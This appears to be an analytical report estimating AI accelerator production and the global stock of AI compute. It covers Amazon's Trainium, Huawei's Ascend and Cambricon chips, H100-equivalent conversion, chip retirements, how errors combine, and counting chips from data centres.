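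The missing share could grow. In August, Liu (2026) reported in *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role* that Google was adding further partners. In November, DIGITIMES's *TPU成雲端AI晶片市場二把手 聯發科拚上位ASIC獨家供應商* (2026) described MediaTek as trying to become the sole supplier. Broadcom has a contract to design and supply TPUs through 2031, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*, so it will remain a useful source for some time. Analysts will need to add an estimate for each of the other partners.

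### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs the Trainium chips with help from Marvell and Alchip, which reportedly earn much less from this work than Broadcom does from TPUs. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, but Amazon doesn't disclose its total spending on the chips, so we can't divide that total by the unit cost to estimate how many are made.

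Epoch AI instead starts from the 1.4 million Trainium2s that Amazon disclosed. Its earlier estimate of the total, based on data-centre sites, was much too high. To spread the 1.4 million chips over time, it uses a SemiAnalysis chart of relative production, which shows about four times as many Trainium2s in 2025 as in 2024, with 40–45% of the 2025 chips made in the first half. Epoch AI therefore estimates that Amazon received about 300,000 in 2024 and 1.1 million in 2025. The total is fairly reliable, but the timing is less certain because it is based on the heights of bars in a chart, which shows when TSMC packaged the chips, not when Amazon received them.

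Estimates for Amazon's older chips, Trainium1 and Inferentia, differ by a factor of five. The same chart implies about 200,000 in 2024. The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips that year, and subtracting the Trainium2s leaves about 1 million. The disagreement matters less for compute, because the older chips are only about 30% as powerful as Trainium2. They would make up about 4% of Amazon's custom-chip compute on the lower count and 18% on the higher one.

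Trainium3 is harder to count. It became generally available in December 2025, and two months later Amazon said the chip was in use but not how many it had. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 180,000 for 2025 dates from February 2025, ten months before the launch. Epoch AI left Trainium3 out of its sales estimates. It projected 390,000 Trainium chips for the first quarter of 2026, plus or minus 30%, and treated them all as Trainium2s.

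Chiam and colleagues expected large numbers of Trainium3s only in the second half of 2026, because the wafers had started production early that year. Packaging data allow a rough estimate for all of 2026. If about 1.2 million Trainium2s entered packaging in 2025 and used 65,000 wafers, as Morgan Stanley estimated, each wafer held about 18 or 19 chips. At the same rate, the 88,000 wafers in the bank's May forecast for 2026 would hold about 1.6 million. The true number is lower if Trainium3 packages are larger. It could be higher if Amazon has gained capacity since May, and Chen reported in September that Annapurna was getting more of TSMC's 3 nm output. Chiam and colleagues also say that Trainium is starting to use Intel's EMIB packaging, which would add to the total.

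In October 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, according to Wallstreetcn. That is roughly 570,000 in a quarter, including the GPUs that Amazon buys from Nvidia. Trainium2 deliveries had grown by about 17% a quarter in 2025. If Trainium deliveries had continued to grow at that rate from 390,000 in the first quarter of 2026, they would have reached about 530,000 by the third quarter, leaving room for very few Nvidia GPUs. Growth in the number of Trainium chips had therefore probably slowed, perhaps because Amazon was replacing Trainium2s with fewer, faster Trainium3s. A delay between delivery and installation could also explain part of the gap.

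Amazon's revenue from custom chips, which EconoTimes reports was running at $25 billion a year, is of limited use for estimating how many AI chips it makes. Its custom chips also include Graviton, a general-purpose server CPU, and its customers rent Trainium by the hour. A rented chip brings in revenue every year it is in use, so the revenue depends on how many chips Amazon has accumulated, not just on how many it made that year. Amazon plans to offer Trainium outside its own cloud from late 2027. If it sells the chips outright, analysts may get their first market price for them.

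### Meta's MTIA and Microsoft's Maia

Meta and Microsoft also design AI chips, called MTIA and Maia. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of its data on who owns AI compute because the two companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon. Chiam and colleagues likewise expected MTIA volumes in 2026 to be much lower than those of the other accelerators moving to 3 nm.

Meta spent $987 million with Broadcom in 2024, which puts a loose limit on the number of MTIA chips it bought. If all of that had gone on chips at the price of a TPU v6e, it would have bought about 240,000. The real price could be quite different, and some of the money may have paid for networking or design work. In September 2026, Tan said that Broadcom expected to start production shipments of a new MTIA chip that quarter, so leaving MTIA out is likely to cause a larger error in 2027 than it did in 2025.

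## Estimates of Chinese AI chip production

Huawei's Ascend chips are the most widely made AI accelerators designed in China. The company has no listed shares and doesn't report Ascend revenue each quarter, so analysts can't divide revenue by price as they do for Nvidia. It also obtained some parts through another company and some, allegedly, through smuggling. Outside estimates of its 2025 output range from 200,000 to 805,000 chips.

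Nearly all of that output was the 910B, which has one logic die, and the 910C, which combines two 910B dies in one package.

| Who made the estimate | 910B | 910C | All Ascends | Logic dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | – | – | up to 200,000 | 200,000–400,000 |
| Bloomberg | – | about 300,000 | – | up to 1 million |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 1.05 million |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 1.46 million |
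| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 1.4 million |

In the last column, Bloomberg's die count is the one it reported, and the other figures are based on one die per 910B and two per 910C. The bank Mizuho also expected more than 700,000 Ascends, in a note quoted by Wccftech.

### What each figure counts

The lowest figure, 200,000 chips a year, comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, who gave it to Congress in June 2025. Reuters' *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* (2025) describes it as the most Huawei could produce that year, so it was a forecast of capacity made about halfway through the year.

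Epoch AI's suspicion that the figure left out chips with foreign parts has some support. In August, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote that the department expected Huawei to "indigenously manufacture only up to 200,000" Ascends. Taken strictly, "indigenously" would exclude almost every Ascend, because China made very little HBM in 2025. The department more likely meant chips whose logic dies came from SMIC, China's largest foundry.

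Bloomberg's figure of 300,000 covers only the 910C. According to *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, Gulf News' reprint of Bloomberg's text, Huawei planned to sell 200,000 of them and reserve about 100,000 for its own cloud unit and possibly some state projects. The 200,000 for sale is unrelated to Kessler's 200,000.

In the same report, Bloomberg said Huawei would have up to 1 million dies for 2025. The 300,000 910Cs would use 600,000 of those, leaving up to 400,000 for 910Bs. The total would be up to 700,000 chips, the same as Bernstein's. Bloomberg's die figure includes inventory, so Huawei may not have packaged them all, but the report is much closer to the higher estimates than the 300,000 figure for 910Cs alone suggests.

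The sources still disagree about the number of 910Cs, which affects estimates of computing power more than estimates of total chips. Epoch AI's figures imply about 0.77 H100e for a 910C and 0.35 for a 910B. At those rates, Bernstein's 700,000 chips provide about 390,000 H100e and SemiAnalysis's 805,000 provide about 550,000, so SemiAnalysis's estimate is 40% higher in computing power but only 15% higher in chips.

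### The dies from TSMC

SemiAnalysis explains its estimate in the most detail. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) report in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Huawei got them by buying about $500 million of wafers through a company called Sophgo, and calculate that the dies were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs.

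SemiAnalysis also estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs. Huawei's chips for the two years would have needed about 2 million dies, or 2.7 million if a quarter were lost in packaging. The dies from TSMC could therefore have supplied every Ascend in both years without any from SMIC.

The loss rate comes from the think tank CSIS, whose sources said that about 75% of 910Cs had survived packaging, as TrendForce reports. CSIS counted fewer TSMC dies, just over 2 million. On that count, SMIC would have had to supply roughly 700,000 dies to reach SemiAnalysis's totals.

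Teardowns suggest that TSMC's dies were important. The research firm TechInsights took apart several 910Cs and found TSMC logic dies and older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that TechInsights, the US government and others had found TSMC dies in every 910B and 910C they examined.

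If half of all 910Cs had used SMIC dies, the chance of finding only TSMC dies in five randomly chosen chips would be about 3%. But the chips that reach foreign laboratories aren't a random sample, and they may come disproportionately from early batches. A teardown can identify a die's design and maker, but it gives only a rough idea of when the chip was assembled and can't show how many chips Huawei made. Notebookcheck reports that TSMC said the die in the 910C was the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a more recent product. Huawei could have packaged an old die at any time since.

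### What SMIC could make

Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for its most advanced processes at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, which they call conservative. To estimate Ascend output from these capacity figures, an analyst also needs the yield and the share of wafers that SMIC allocates to Huawei.

Mizuho estimated SMIC's yield at about 30%. The table compares that with a yield of 60%, using the 910C's die size of about 665 mm², which allows around 80 dies per wafer. Both columns assume that 75% of packages survive.

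| | 30% yield | 60% yield |
|---|---|---|
| Dies on 1,000 wafers | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Working dies | 24,000 | 48,000 |
| 910Cs after packaging | 9,000 | 18,000 |
| Wafers needed for 200,000 910Cs | 22,200 | 11,100 |
| Share of a year's capacity at 45,000 wafers a month | 4% | 2% |

Doubling the yield doubles the number of chips, because SMIC can test the dies and package only the good ones. Huawei's share of the wafers could matter even more. Even at the lower yield, SMIC could have made 200,000 910Cs with 4% of its capacity and a million with 20%. Patel and colleagues use this argument to reject the Commerce Department's figure as a limit on what SMIC could produce.

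Their statements about SMIC are not entirely consistent. They write that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month, but those wafers hold only 1.6 million dies even if every die works, so "millions a year" would fit. They also expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, yet elsewhere they write that Huawei could make 1.175 million chips with unlimited memory.

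The capacity figure is also from too late in the year to be of much use in estimating 2025 output. 3DTested reports JP Morgan's estimate that SMIC takes about six months to finish a wafer and that packaging and module assembly take another two. Chips completed in 2025 would therefore have come from wafers started between about May 2024 and April 2025, when SMIC had less capacity.

Huawei should get more chips from each wafer with its new Ascend 950. Epoch AI reports that the 950 has two dies of about 400 mm² each. About 140 of these dies fit on a wafer, and smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, a process that yields 30% at 665 mm² yields about 48% at 400 mm², so each wafer would provide nearly three times as many working dies. The actual gain may be smaller because SMIC makes the 950 on a newer process, which could have more defects.

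### The memory stockpile

Patel and colleagues argue that memory, not logic, limited Huawei's output. Chinese companies had acquired 13 million HBM stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so these were enough for about 1.6 million chips if none were lost in packaging, or 1.3 million if 20% of packages failed.

Bernstein disagreed that memory was the bottleneck, and expected foundry capacity and advanced packaging to limit Chinese output in 2025. Both views could be right at different times, because Huawei started the year with a large stock of memory, which Patel and colleagues expected to run short only towards the end.

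Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had 45 million gigabytes of memory left for 2026, which would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or about 166 million gigabytes at 16 gigabytes each. It then subtracts 122 million gigabytes for the 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs made in late 2024 and 2025, allowing for 20% packaging losses.

The remainder is the difference between two much larger numbers, so small errors in either can change it a lot. The remaining memory would be enough for only 150,000 910Cs if Huawei got 70% of the stacks, but 410,000 if it got 90%.

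Smuggled memory adds to the uncertainty. Patel and colleagues allege that after the US restricted HBM exports, the distributor CoAsia supplied Samsung memory to Faraday, a chip design company, which had it packaged with a cheap logic die. The rules still allowed exports of such packages, and Chinese buyers could remove the memory by melting the solder. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis thought this route had closed, because the companies' revenue had returned to normal. Epoch AI still includes smuggled memory in its model for 2026. It estimates the amount by treating unusually high revenue at the two companies as HBM sales at $15 a gigabyte, a method Epoch AI calls highly speculative.

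### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI's September 2026 study of Huawei's roadmap matches each source of memory to the chips that can use it, then adds up the chips. The last column below converts the chip counts to H100 equivalents (H100e), at about 0.5 for a 950 and 0.8 for a 910C.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably made in China | 750,000 | 380,000 |
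| 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, with a total capacity of 23 million H100e. Huawei's 880,000 H100e is 3.8% of that, because the company makes about a quarter as many chips and each has, on average, less than a sixth of the computing power of an Nvidia chip. Huawei's compute grows more slowly than its chip count because the 950 has less computing power than the 910C when measured in H100e.

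Half of Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million chips, the 750,000 950PRs, comes from a production target that Tom's Hardware reported, not from the memory calculation. Epoch AI checked only that Chinese suppliers could plausibly provide the memory for them. It notes that its total is close to the 1.5 million Ascends that Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. If that figure and the 950PR target both reflect Huawei's plans, the match is weak evidence that Huawei would achieve them.

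The estimate for Chinese-made HBM depends heavily on assumptions about timing. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT's HBM production would grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. It treats 30,000 as the rate at the end of the year and assumes that a finished chip appears five months after its memory wafer enters production. Together, these assumptions reduce the estimated number of chips with Chinese HBM by a factor of four, from nearly a million 950DTs to 240,000.

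Epoch AI's conclusion about Huawei's share of compute is much less sensitive than its chip count. Adding 750,000 950DTs would raise Huawei's output to about 1.26 million H100e, or 5.5% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI puts the share at 6% even at the extremes of its intervals. Morgan Stanley's packaging figures from May imply far more than 5.9 million Nvidia chips, which would make Huawei's share even smaller.

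More Chinese memory would not close the gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's output by 2028. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as CXMT and XMC can supply to Huawei, and 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's compute per gigabyte would grow from 2.7 times Huawei's to about 9 times over the same period. Multiplying these ratios puts Nvidia's total compute output at about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Huawei could by then produce roughly 1 million H100e a year with Chinese HBM alone. Even if it also smuggled ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers provided, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's.

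### How the 2026 forecasts look now

In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910C chips and 100,000 of a new four-die chip in 2026. The same month, Patel and colleagues expected Chinese-made HBM to be enough for only 250,000–300,000 910Cs, and thought Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends without more foreign memory.

Epoch AI's figure for chips with Chinese HBM is 240,000, almost the same as that of Patel and colleagues, although the chips it counts carry less memory. Most of the difference between Patel and colleagues' forecast and Epoch AI's 1.5 million comes from the 950PR. Patel and colleagues had mentioned slower memory as an option but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale use. Huawei used it in the 950PR, which is designed for the stage of running a model that depends least on memory speed. Bloomberg's forecast did not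 include this change either, and according to Epoch AI the 950DT that Huawei is making has two compute dies, not four.

Later reports suggest memory is still scarce. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that Huawei had raised the indicated price of a 950DT card by 20–50% in two months, to more than $37,000. Epoch AI had assumed about $20,000. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that Huawei acknowledged the same month that it could not make enough chips to meet demand. Higher prices and shortages are compatible with record output, since demand may have grown faster than supply.

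A report from late November casts more doubt on whether the 240,000 950DTs were made. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. Without the 240,000 chips, Huawei's total would fall to 1.26 million and its compute from 3.8% to 3.3% of Nvidia's.

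Huawei's chairman Eric Xu has said that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) ("The head of Huawei"). Nvidia's Hopper sales to China were below $890 million in the quarter to July, and Huawei could match that revenue by selling only about 24,000 950DTs at the September price.

Huawei's revenue forecast is another reason to doubt the 1.5 million figure. Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That works out to about $8,000 per chip for 1.5 million chips, less than Cambricon charged in 2025 for a chip about half as fast. Huawei may be keeping many chips for its own cloud, or may have expected to sell fewer than 1.5 million during the year. The forecast also predates the September price rises.

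### Cambricon's disclosed count

Cambricon, which is listed in Shanghai, publishes its unit counts, while analysts have to infer Huawei's. It produced 127,673 chips in 2025, up 409.84% from the previous year, which implies 25,042 in 2024. The total includes small chips for devices outside data centres, so analysts still have to estimate how many were AI accelerators.

Epoch AI estimates how many of the 117,436 chips Cambricon sold in 2025 were Siyuan 590s, the company's main AI chip. The reported growth rate implies that Cambricon sold 38,943 chips in 2024. Other estimates put 2024 sales of the Siyuan 590 at 25,000–26,000, so Epoch AI treats 25,042 of the 38,943 as Siyuan 590s and the other 13,901 as small chips. Small chips brought in 6.54 million yuan in 2024, or about 471 yuan each. At the same price, 2025 revenue from small chips implies sales of 7,204, which leaves 110,232 Siyuan 590s.

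One step in this calculation is doubtful, because the 25,042 covers all the chips Cambricon produced in 2024, not just its Siyuan 590s. Some of the extra sales could have come from earlier stock. But the correction removes only 6% of the 2025 total, so even a large error in it would change the total little. The Siyuan 590s had a combined capacity of about 29,000 H100e, roughly a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates for Huawei that year.

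JP Morgan expected Cambricon to get only 25,000–30,000 large chips from SMIC in 2025, according to 3DTested. That is less than a quarter of the production reported in the annual report. The production lag makes the gap harder to explain, since it should have made JP Morgan's wafer-stage count higher than Cambricon's production figure. Goldman Sachs's estimate of 142,000, also reported in 3DTested, was only 11% too high.

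Bloomberg reported that Cambricon's target for 2026 was 500,000 chips, of which up to 300,000 would be Siyuan 590s and newer 690s, so counting all 500,000 as top models would overstate its planned compute. JP Morgan expected SMIC to make 300,000–350,000 large chips for Cambricon. Cambricon faces the same memory shortage as Huawei and had raised the 690's indicated price by 20–30% by September, according to China Economic Review.

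### The case for high and low estimates

The case for a high estimate of Huawei's output rests mainly on parts it already had. Its TSMC dies and foreign HBM were enough for more than a million chips, and teardowns have found both in finished Ascends. SMIC needed to devote only a few percent of its wafers to Huawei to add hundreds of thousands more. Chinese companies have also found ways around shortages that analysts expected to stop them, as Huawei did with the 950PR.

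The case for a low estimate is that Huawei still has to turn its stockpiled parts into finished chips. Bloomberg's sources said that Huawei had struggled to ship 910Cs for much of 2025, that yields were poor and that packaging two dies together was difficult. Epoch AI's forecast relies on SemiAnalysis's count of the HBM stockpile, so an error in that count would affect both estimates. The stockpile is also finite. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei would have 240,000 HBM-equipped chips in 2026, close to the Commerce Department's figure for 2025.

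The evidence favours a 2025 total of 700,000–800,000 Ascends. Estimates from Bernstein, Mizuho and SemiAnalysis fall in or near that range, and Bloomberg's die count is consistent with its lower end. The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 could still be right for chips with SMIC dies, since the TSMC dies could have supplied the rest. The 2026 figure of 1.5 million looks more likely too high than too low, because it depends on Huawei meeting its 950PR target and Chinese HBM arriving on schedule.

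## From chips sold to the global stock of compute

The compute stock is the total capacity of all the AI chips in existence at a given date. To estimate it from yearly sales, an analyst converts each model's sales to a common unit, adds up the years and subtracts the chips that owners have retired:

compute stock = sum of (chips sold × H100e per chip) − retired capacity

### H100-equivalents

A plain count of chips gives an A100 from 2020 the same weight as a B200, which is eight times as fast. Epoch AI therefore converts each chip to H100 equivalents (H100e) by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of the H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second and the A100 624 trillion, so an A100 counts as 0.315 H100e. The 147,645 A100s in Epoch AI's estimate for the first quarter of 2022 come to about 46,600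 H100e.

Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that speed for the H100, 3,958 trillion, because it assumes "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. An analyst who compares one chip's sparse figure with another's ordinary figure will get their relative speed wrong by a factor of two. For some Chinese chips, the speed itself is uncertain. Published figures for Huawei's 910B imply between 0.28 and 0.40 H100e.

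Peak speed also leaves out memory. An H200 has 76% more memory than an H100, and a B300 has 50% more than a B200, but the conversion treats the chips in each pair as equal. Memory and the connections between chips can limit performance before arithmetic speed does, especially in inference. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that takes both into account (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). On this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold (Epoch AI, *Data Insights*), so a total in H100e would have missed much of the growth.

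The unit measures what chips could do at full speed, but they rarely run that fast all the time. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centres typically use an average of 60–80% of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

### Adding up the years

The table adds up the quarterly estimates that Epoch AI had published by late January 2026.

| Year | Sold in the year (H100e) | Total sold since 2022 (H100e) |
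|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 million | 0.3 million |
| 2023 | 1.3 million | 1.6 million |
| 2024 | 5.3 million | 6.9 million |
| 2025 (incomplete) | 11.2 million | 18.1 million |

Earlier that month, Epoch AI had announced a total of "more than 15 million". The 18 million figure includes its upward revision of TPUs, but Nvidia's sales only up to 26 October 2025. Epoch AI later added sales for the rest of the quarter, about 3 million H100e, and lowered its Trainium2 estimate by about 0.7 million H100e. The total for the end of 2025 is now about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

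Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the number of chips shipped by the five largest designers by late 2025 at about 20 million, coincidentally the same as the total in H100-equivalents. The average chip sold up to then was therefore about as fast as an H100. The two totals will diverge as newer chips replace older ones, so readers need to check whether a figure counts chips or H100-equivalents.

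### Retirements

Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its estimate of the stock. It puts a chip's typical lifespan at three to six years, and most of the stock is much younger than that. Chips sold in 2022 make up 1.4% of the 20 million H100e. If owners had scrapped every chip from 2022 and 2023 by the end of 2025, the stock would have been only 8% smaller.

If sales grow by a constant factor *g* each year and every chip lasts *L* years, retired chips make up 1/*g*^*L* of all chips ever sold. The same fraction of each year's sales only replaces chips retired that year.

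| Yearly growth in sales | Retired share if chips last 3 years | Retired share if chips last 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2.5 times | 6% | 0.4% |
| 1.5 times | 30% | 9% |
| 1.2 times | 58% | 33% |

Retirements would therefore start to matter if growth slowed to around 1.5 times a year. That would probably happen in 2028 at the earliest, when the chips sold in 2025 turn three years old. If sales stopped growing, retirements would eventually equal sales and the stock would stop growing.

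Owners may also retire chips before they fail. A B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as an A100, so a company short of electricity has a reason to replace its A100s. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically came out 3.9 years after the chip's release, but that such chips remain in wide use for other purposes.

### Growth and the total in late 2026

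In January 2026, Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales since 2022 and found that they grew 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, sales double every seven months. The interval reflects how far the quarterly figures scatter around the trend, but doesn't include possible errors in the figures.

By October 2026 the estimate was lower, with Epoch AI finding that quarterly additions had grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with about sixfold growth in 2023. The January figure was higher because it averaged the 2023 surge with the slower growth that followed. Growth may have slowed further within the period since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Any such slowdown may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

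These rates allow a rough update of the total. By September 2025, 16 million H100e had been sold, and about 4 million more were sold in the last quarter of that year. If quarterly sales then grew at a rate of 2.5 times a year, another 19 million were sold by the end of September 2026, for a total of about 39 million. Applying the 2.6-fold yearly growth in compute to the 16 million instead gives 42 million. Either way, the total should reach roughly 50 million by the end of 2026.

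### What the total leaves out

Epoch AI's sales data start in 2022 for Nvidia, late 2022 for Google and 2024 for most other designers, and they omit some designers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the data estimates that the omitted AI chips are probably less than 10% of the world's stock, partly because the companies it covers account for most of the HBM and packaging.

Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, but most were probably early versions with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Intel had hoped to sell 200,000–250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each with specifications roughly equal to an H100's. Epoch AI doubts that it did, and even that many chips would have added only about 1% to the total. There is little public information on sales by start-ups such as Cerebras and SambaNova.

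A stock estimated from sales also omits finished chips that haven't been sold. Including the 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly held at the end of 2025 would add 3.5% to the stock.

The gap between chips sold and chips running is larger. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year "within weeks". Of the 20 million H100e, about 16 million were running at the end of 2025 if chips start operating one quarter after sale, or about 12 million if they take two quarters. This timing uncertainty is as large as many of the disagreements over how many chips companies sold.

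### How errors combine

The 90% interval for the whole stock can be narrower than the roughly twofold intervals for individual chips and quarters, because an overestimate for one company may offset an underestimate for another. The interval narrows less if the errors have a common cause.

Suppose that the 20 million H100e consist of 13 million from Nvidia, give or take 2.6 million, 4 million from Google, give or take 1.6 million, and 3 million from everyone else, give or take 1.2 million. If the errors are independent, the analyst squares them, adds the squares and takes the square root:

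√(2.6² + 1.6² + 1.2²) = 3.3 million

The interval for the total is then 16.7–23.3 million. If all three estimates are too high or too low together, the errors add up to 5.4 million, and the interval widens to 14.6–25.4 million. Nvidia's error contributes the most in the independent case, where removing the errors for all the other companies would only reduce the total error from 3.3 million to 2.6 million.

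A single wrong price can affect several companies' counts. Suppose an analyst assumes that memory costs $15 a gigabyte when the true price is $20. The extra $5 a gigabyte would add about $2,400 to the price of a TPU v7 at a 60% margin, and about $1,900 to the B300's premium over the B200 at a 75% margin. Correcting the mistake would lower the TPU v7 count by about 17% and the B300 count by about 4%. Both counts were too high, so the errors don't cancel when the two companies are added together.

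Epoch AI also uses SemiAnalysis's figures for Nvidia's prices, Amazon's production schedule and Huawei's output. Errors in these figures could push the counts in different directions. If SemiAnalysis tended to overestimate everything, its prices would make the Nvidia count too low, while its production figures would make the Huawei count too high.

Errors can also carry over from one quarter to the next. Epoch AI's table lists 1.6 million B200s over five quarters, with a separate interval for each quarter. Treating the quarterly errors as independent gives an interval of about 1.49–1.73 million for the total. But Epoch AI uses the same price range throughout, so if the price is wrong in one quarter, it is probably wrong in all of them. In that case the interval is 1.37–1.87 million, about twice as wide.

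Errors shared across quarters affect the estimated growth rate of the stock less than its estimated size. If every quarter's estimate is 20% too high, the stock is 20% too high, but its growth rate is correct.

### Counting from the data-centre end

Data centres provide another way to count chips because they are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre list describes searching satellite images for large buildings with rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation, then looking for construction permits and company statements about the site.

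Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. At a Google site in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Its model put their capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by the water flow in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, however, Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It now expects its estimates of a site's power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

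To get from power to chips, the analyst divides by the power per chip, including its share of the server and other equipment:

chips = power available for computing ÷ (chip power × overhead)

Company statements are also needed for sites such as Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't work on them. Amazon said that the site had nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips by October 2025 and that it planned to have 1 million by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimated that the site had about 714,000 chips in late December, or about 480,000 H100e, with an interval of 500,000 to 1 million chips.

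By late November 2026, Epoch AI put the site at 1,037 megawatts and 818,000 H100e. At 500 watts per Trainium2 and with Epoch AI's overhead factor of 1.74, that much power would run about 1.19 million chips. At 0.674 H100e each, they would provide about 800,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's figure. This checks the arithmetic but doesn't independently confirm the estimate, because Epoch AI sometimes uses the same formula in reverse to estimate power from a known number of chips.

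Compute per megawatt depends heavily on the type of chip. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, has 1.475 million H100e on 1,246 megawatts, or about 1,180 per megawatt, compared with about 790 at New Carlisle. An analyst who assumed that New Carlisle had the same chips as Colossus 2 would overestimate its compute by about 50%.

The number of chips at a site is a minimum for the number a company has received. Estimating the company's total from it requires an assumption about the share of chips that are elsewhere, and Epoch AI's early Trainium2 estimate got that share wrong.

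### How much the lists cover

Epoch AI's older database of GPU clusters, which has more than 500 entries, covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. For H100s alone, the share was 20–37%. Lists like this over-represent clusters that their owners have announced, so they can't replace sales data for counting chips.

The newer data-centre list started with 13 large US sites, which held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e delivered by then, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44% of global AI compute, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports. By early December the list had grown to 99 sites, but its coverage had risen only to 46% because the world's stock had grown almost as fast.

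The latest estimate of the list's coverage has a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, so 21% to 70% of the world's running AI compute may be at sites the list doesn't include. Many of these sites are probably data centres below 100 megawatts, which get less attention in the news.

The 99 sites have 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing. If they all matched the average of the five largest, about 1,100 H100e per megawatt, they would hold roughly 17 million H100e. Dividing by 46% gives a world total of about 37 million in operation. This is close to the 39–42 million sold by September, but that was almost guaranteed because Epoch AI calculated the 46% from its own sales data. The 17 million is more useful as a rough minimum for the world total, though it isn't fully independent either, since Epoch AI often infers which chips are at a site from its data on who bought them.

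### Owners and users

The sales data give the total stock of compute, and two other datasets break it down. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, whether they owned it or rented it:

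| Developer | Compute used (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the stock if 16 million were running at the time, or about half if 12 million were. Much of the rest served cloud customers, other AI developers, and systems such as those that choose posts and advertisements on Meta's platforms.

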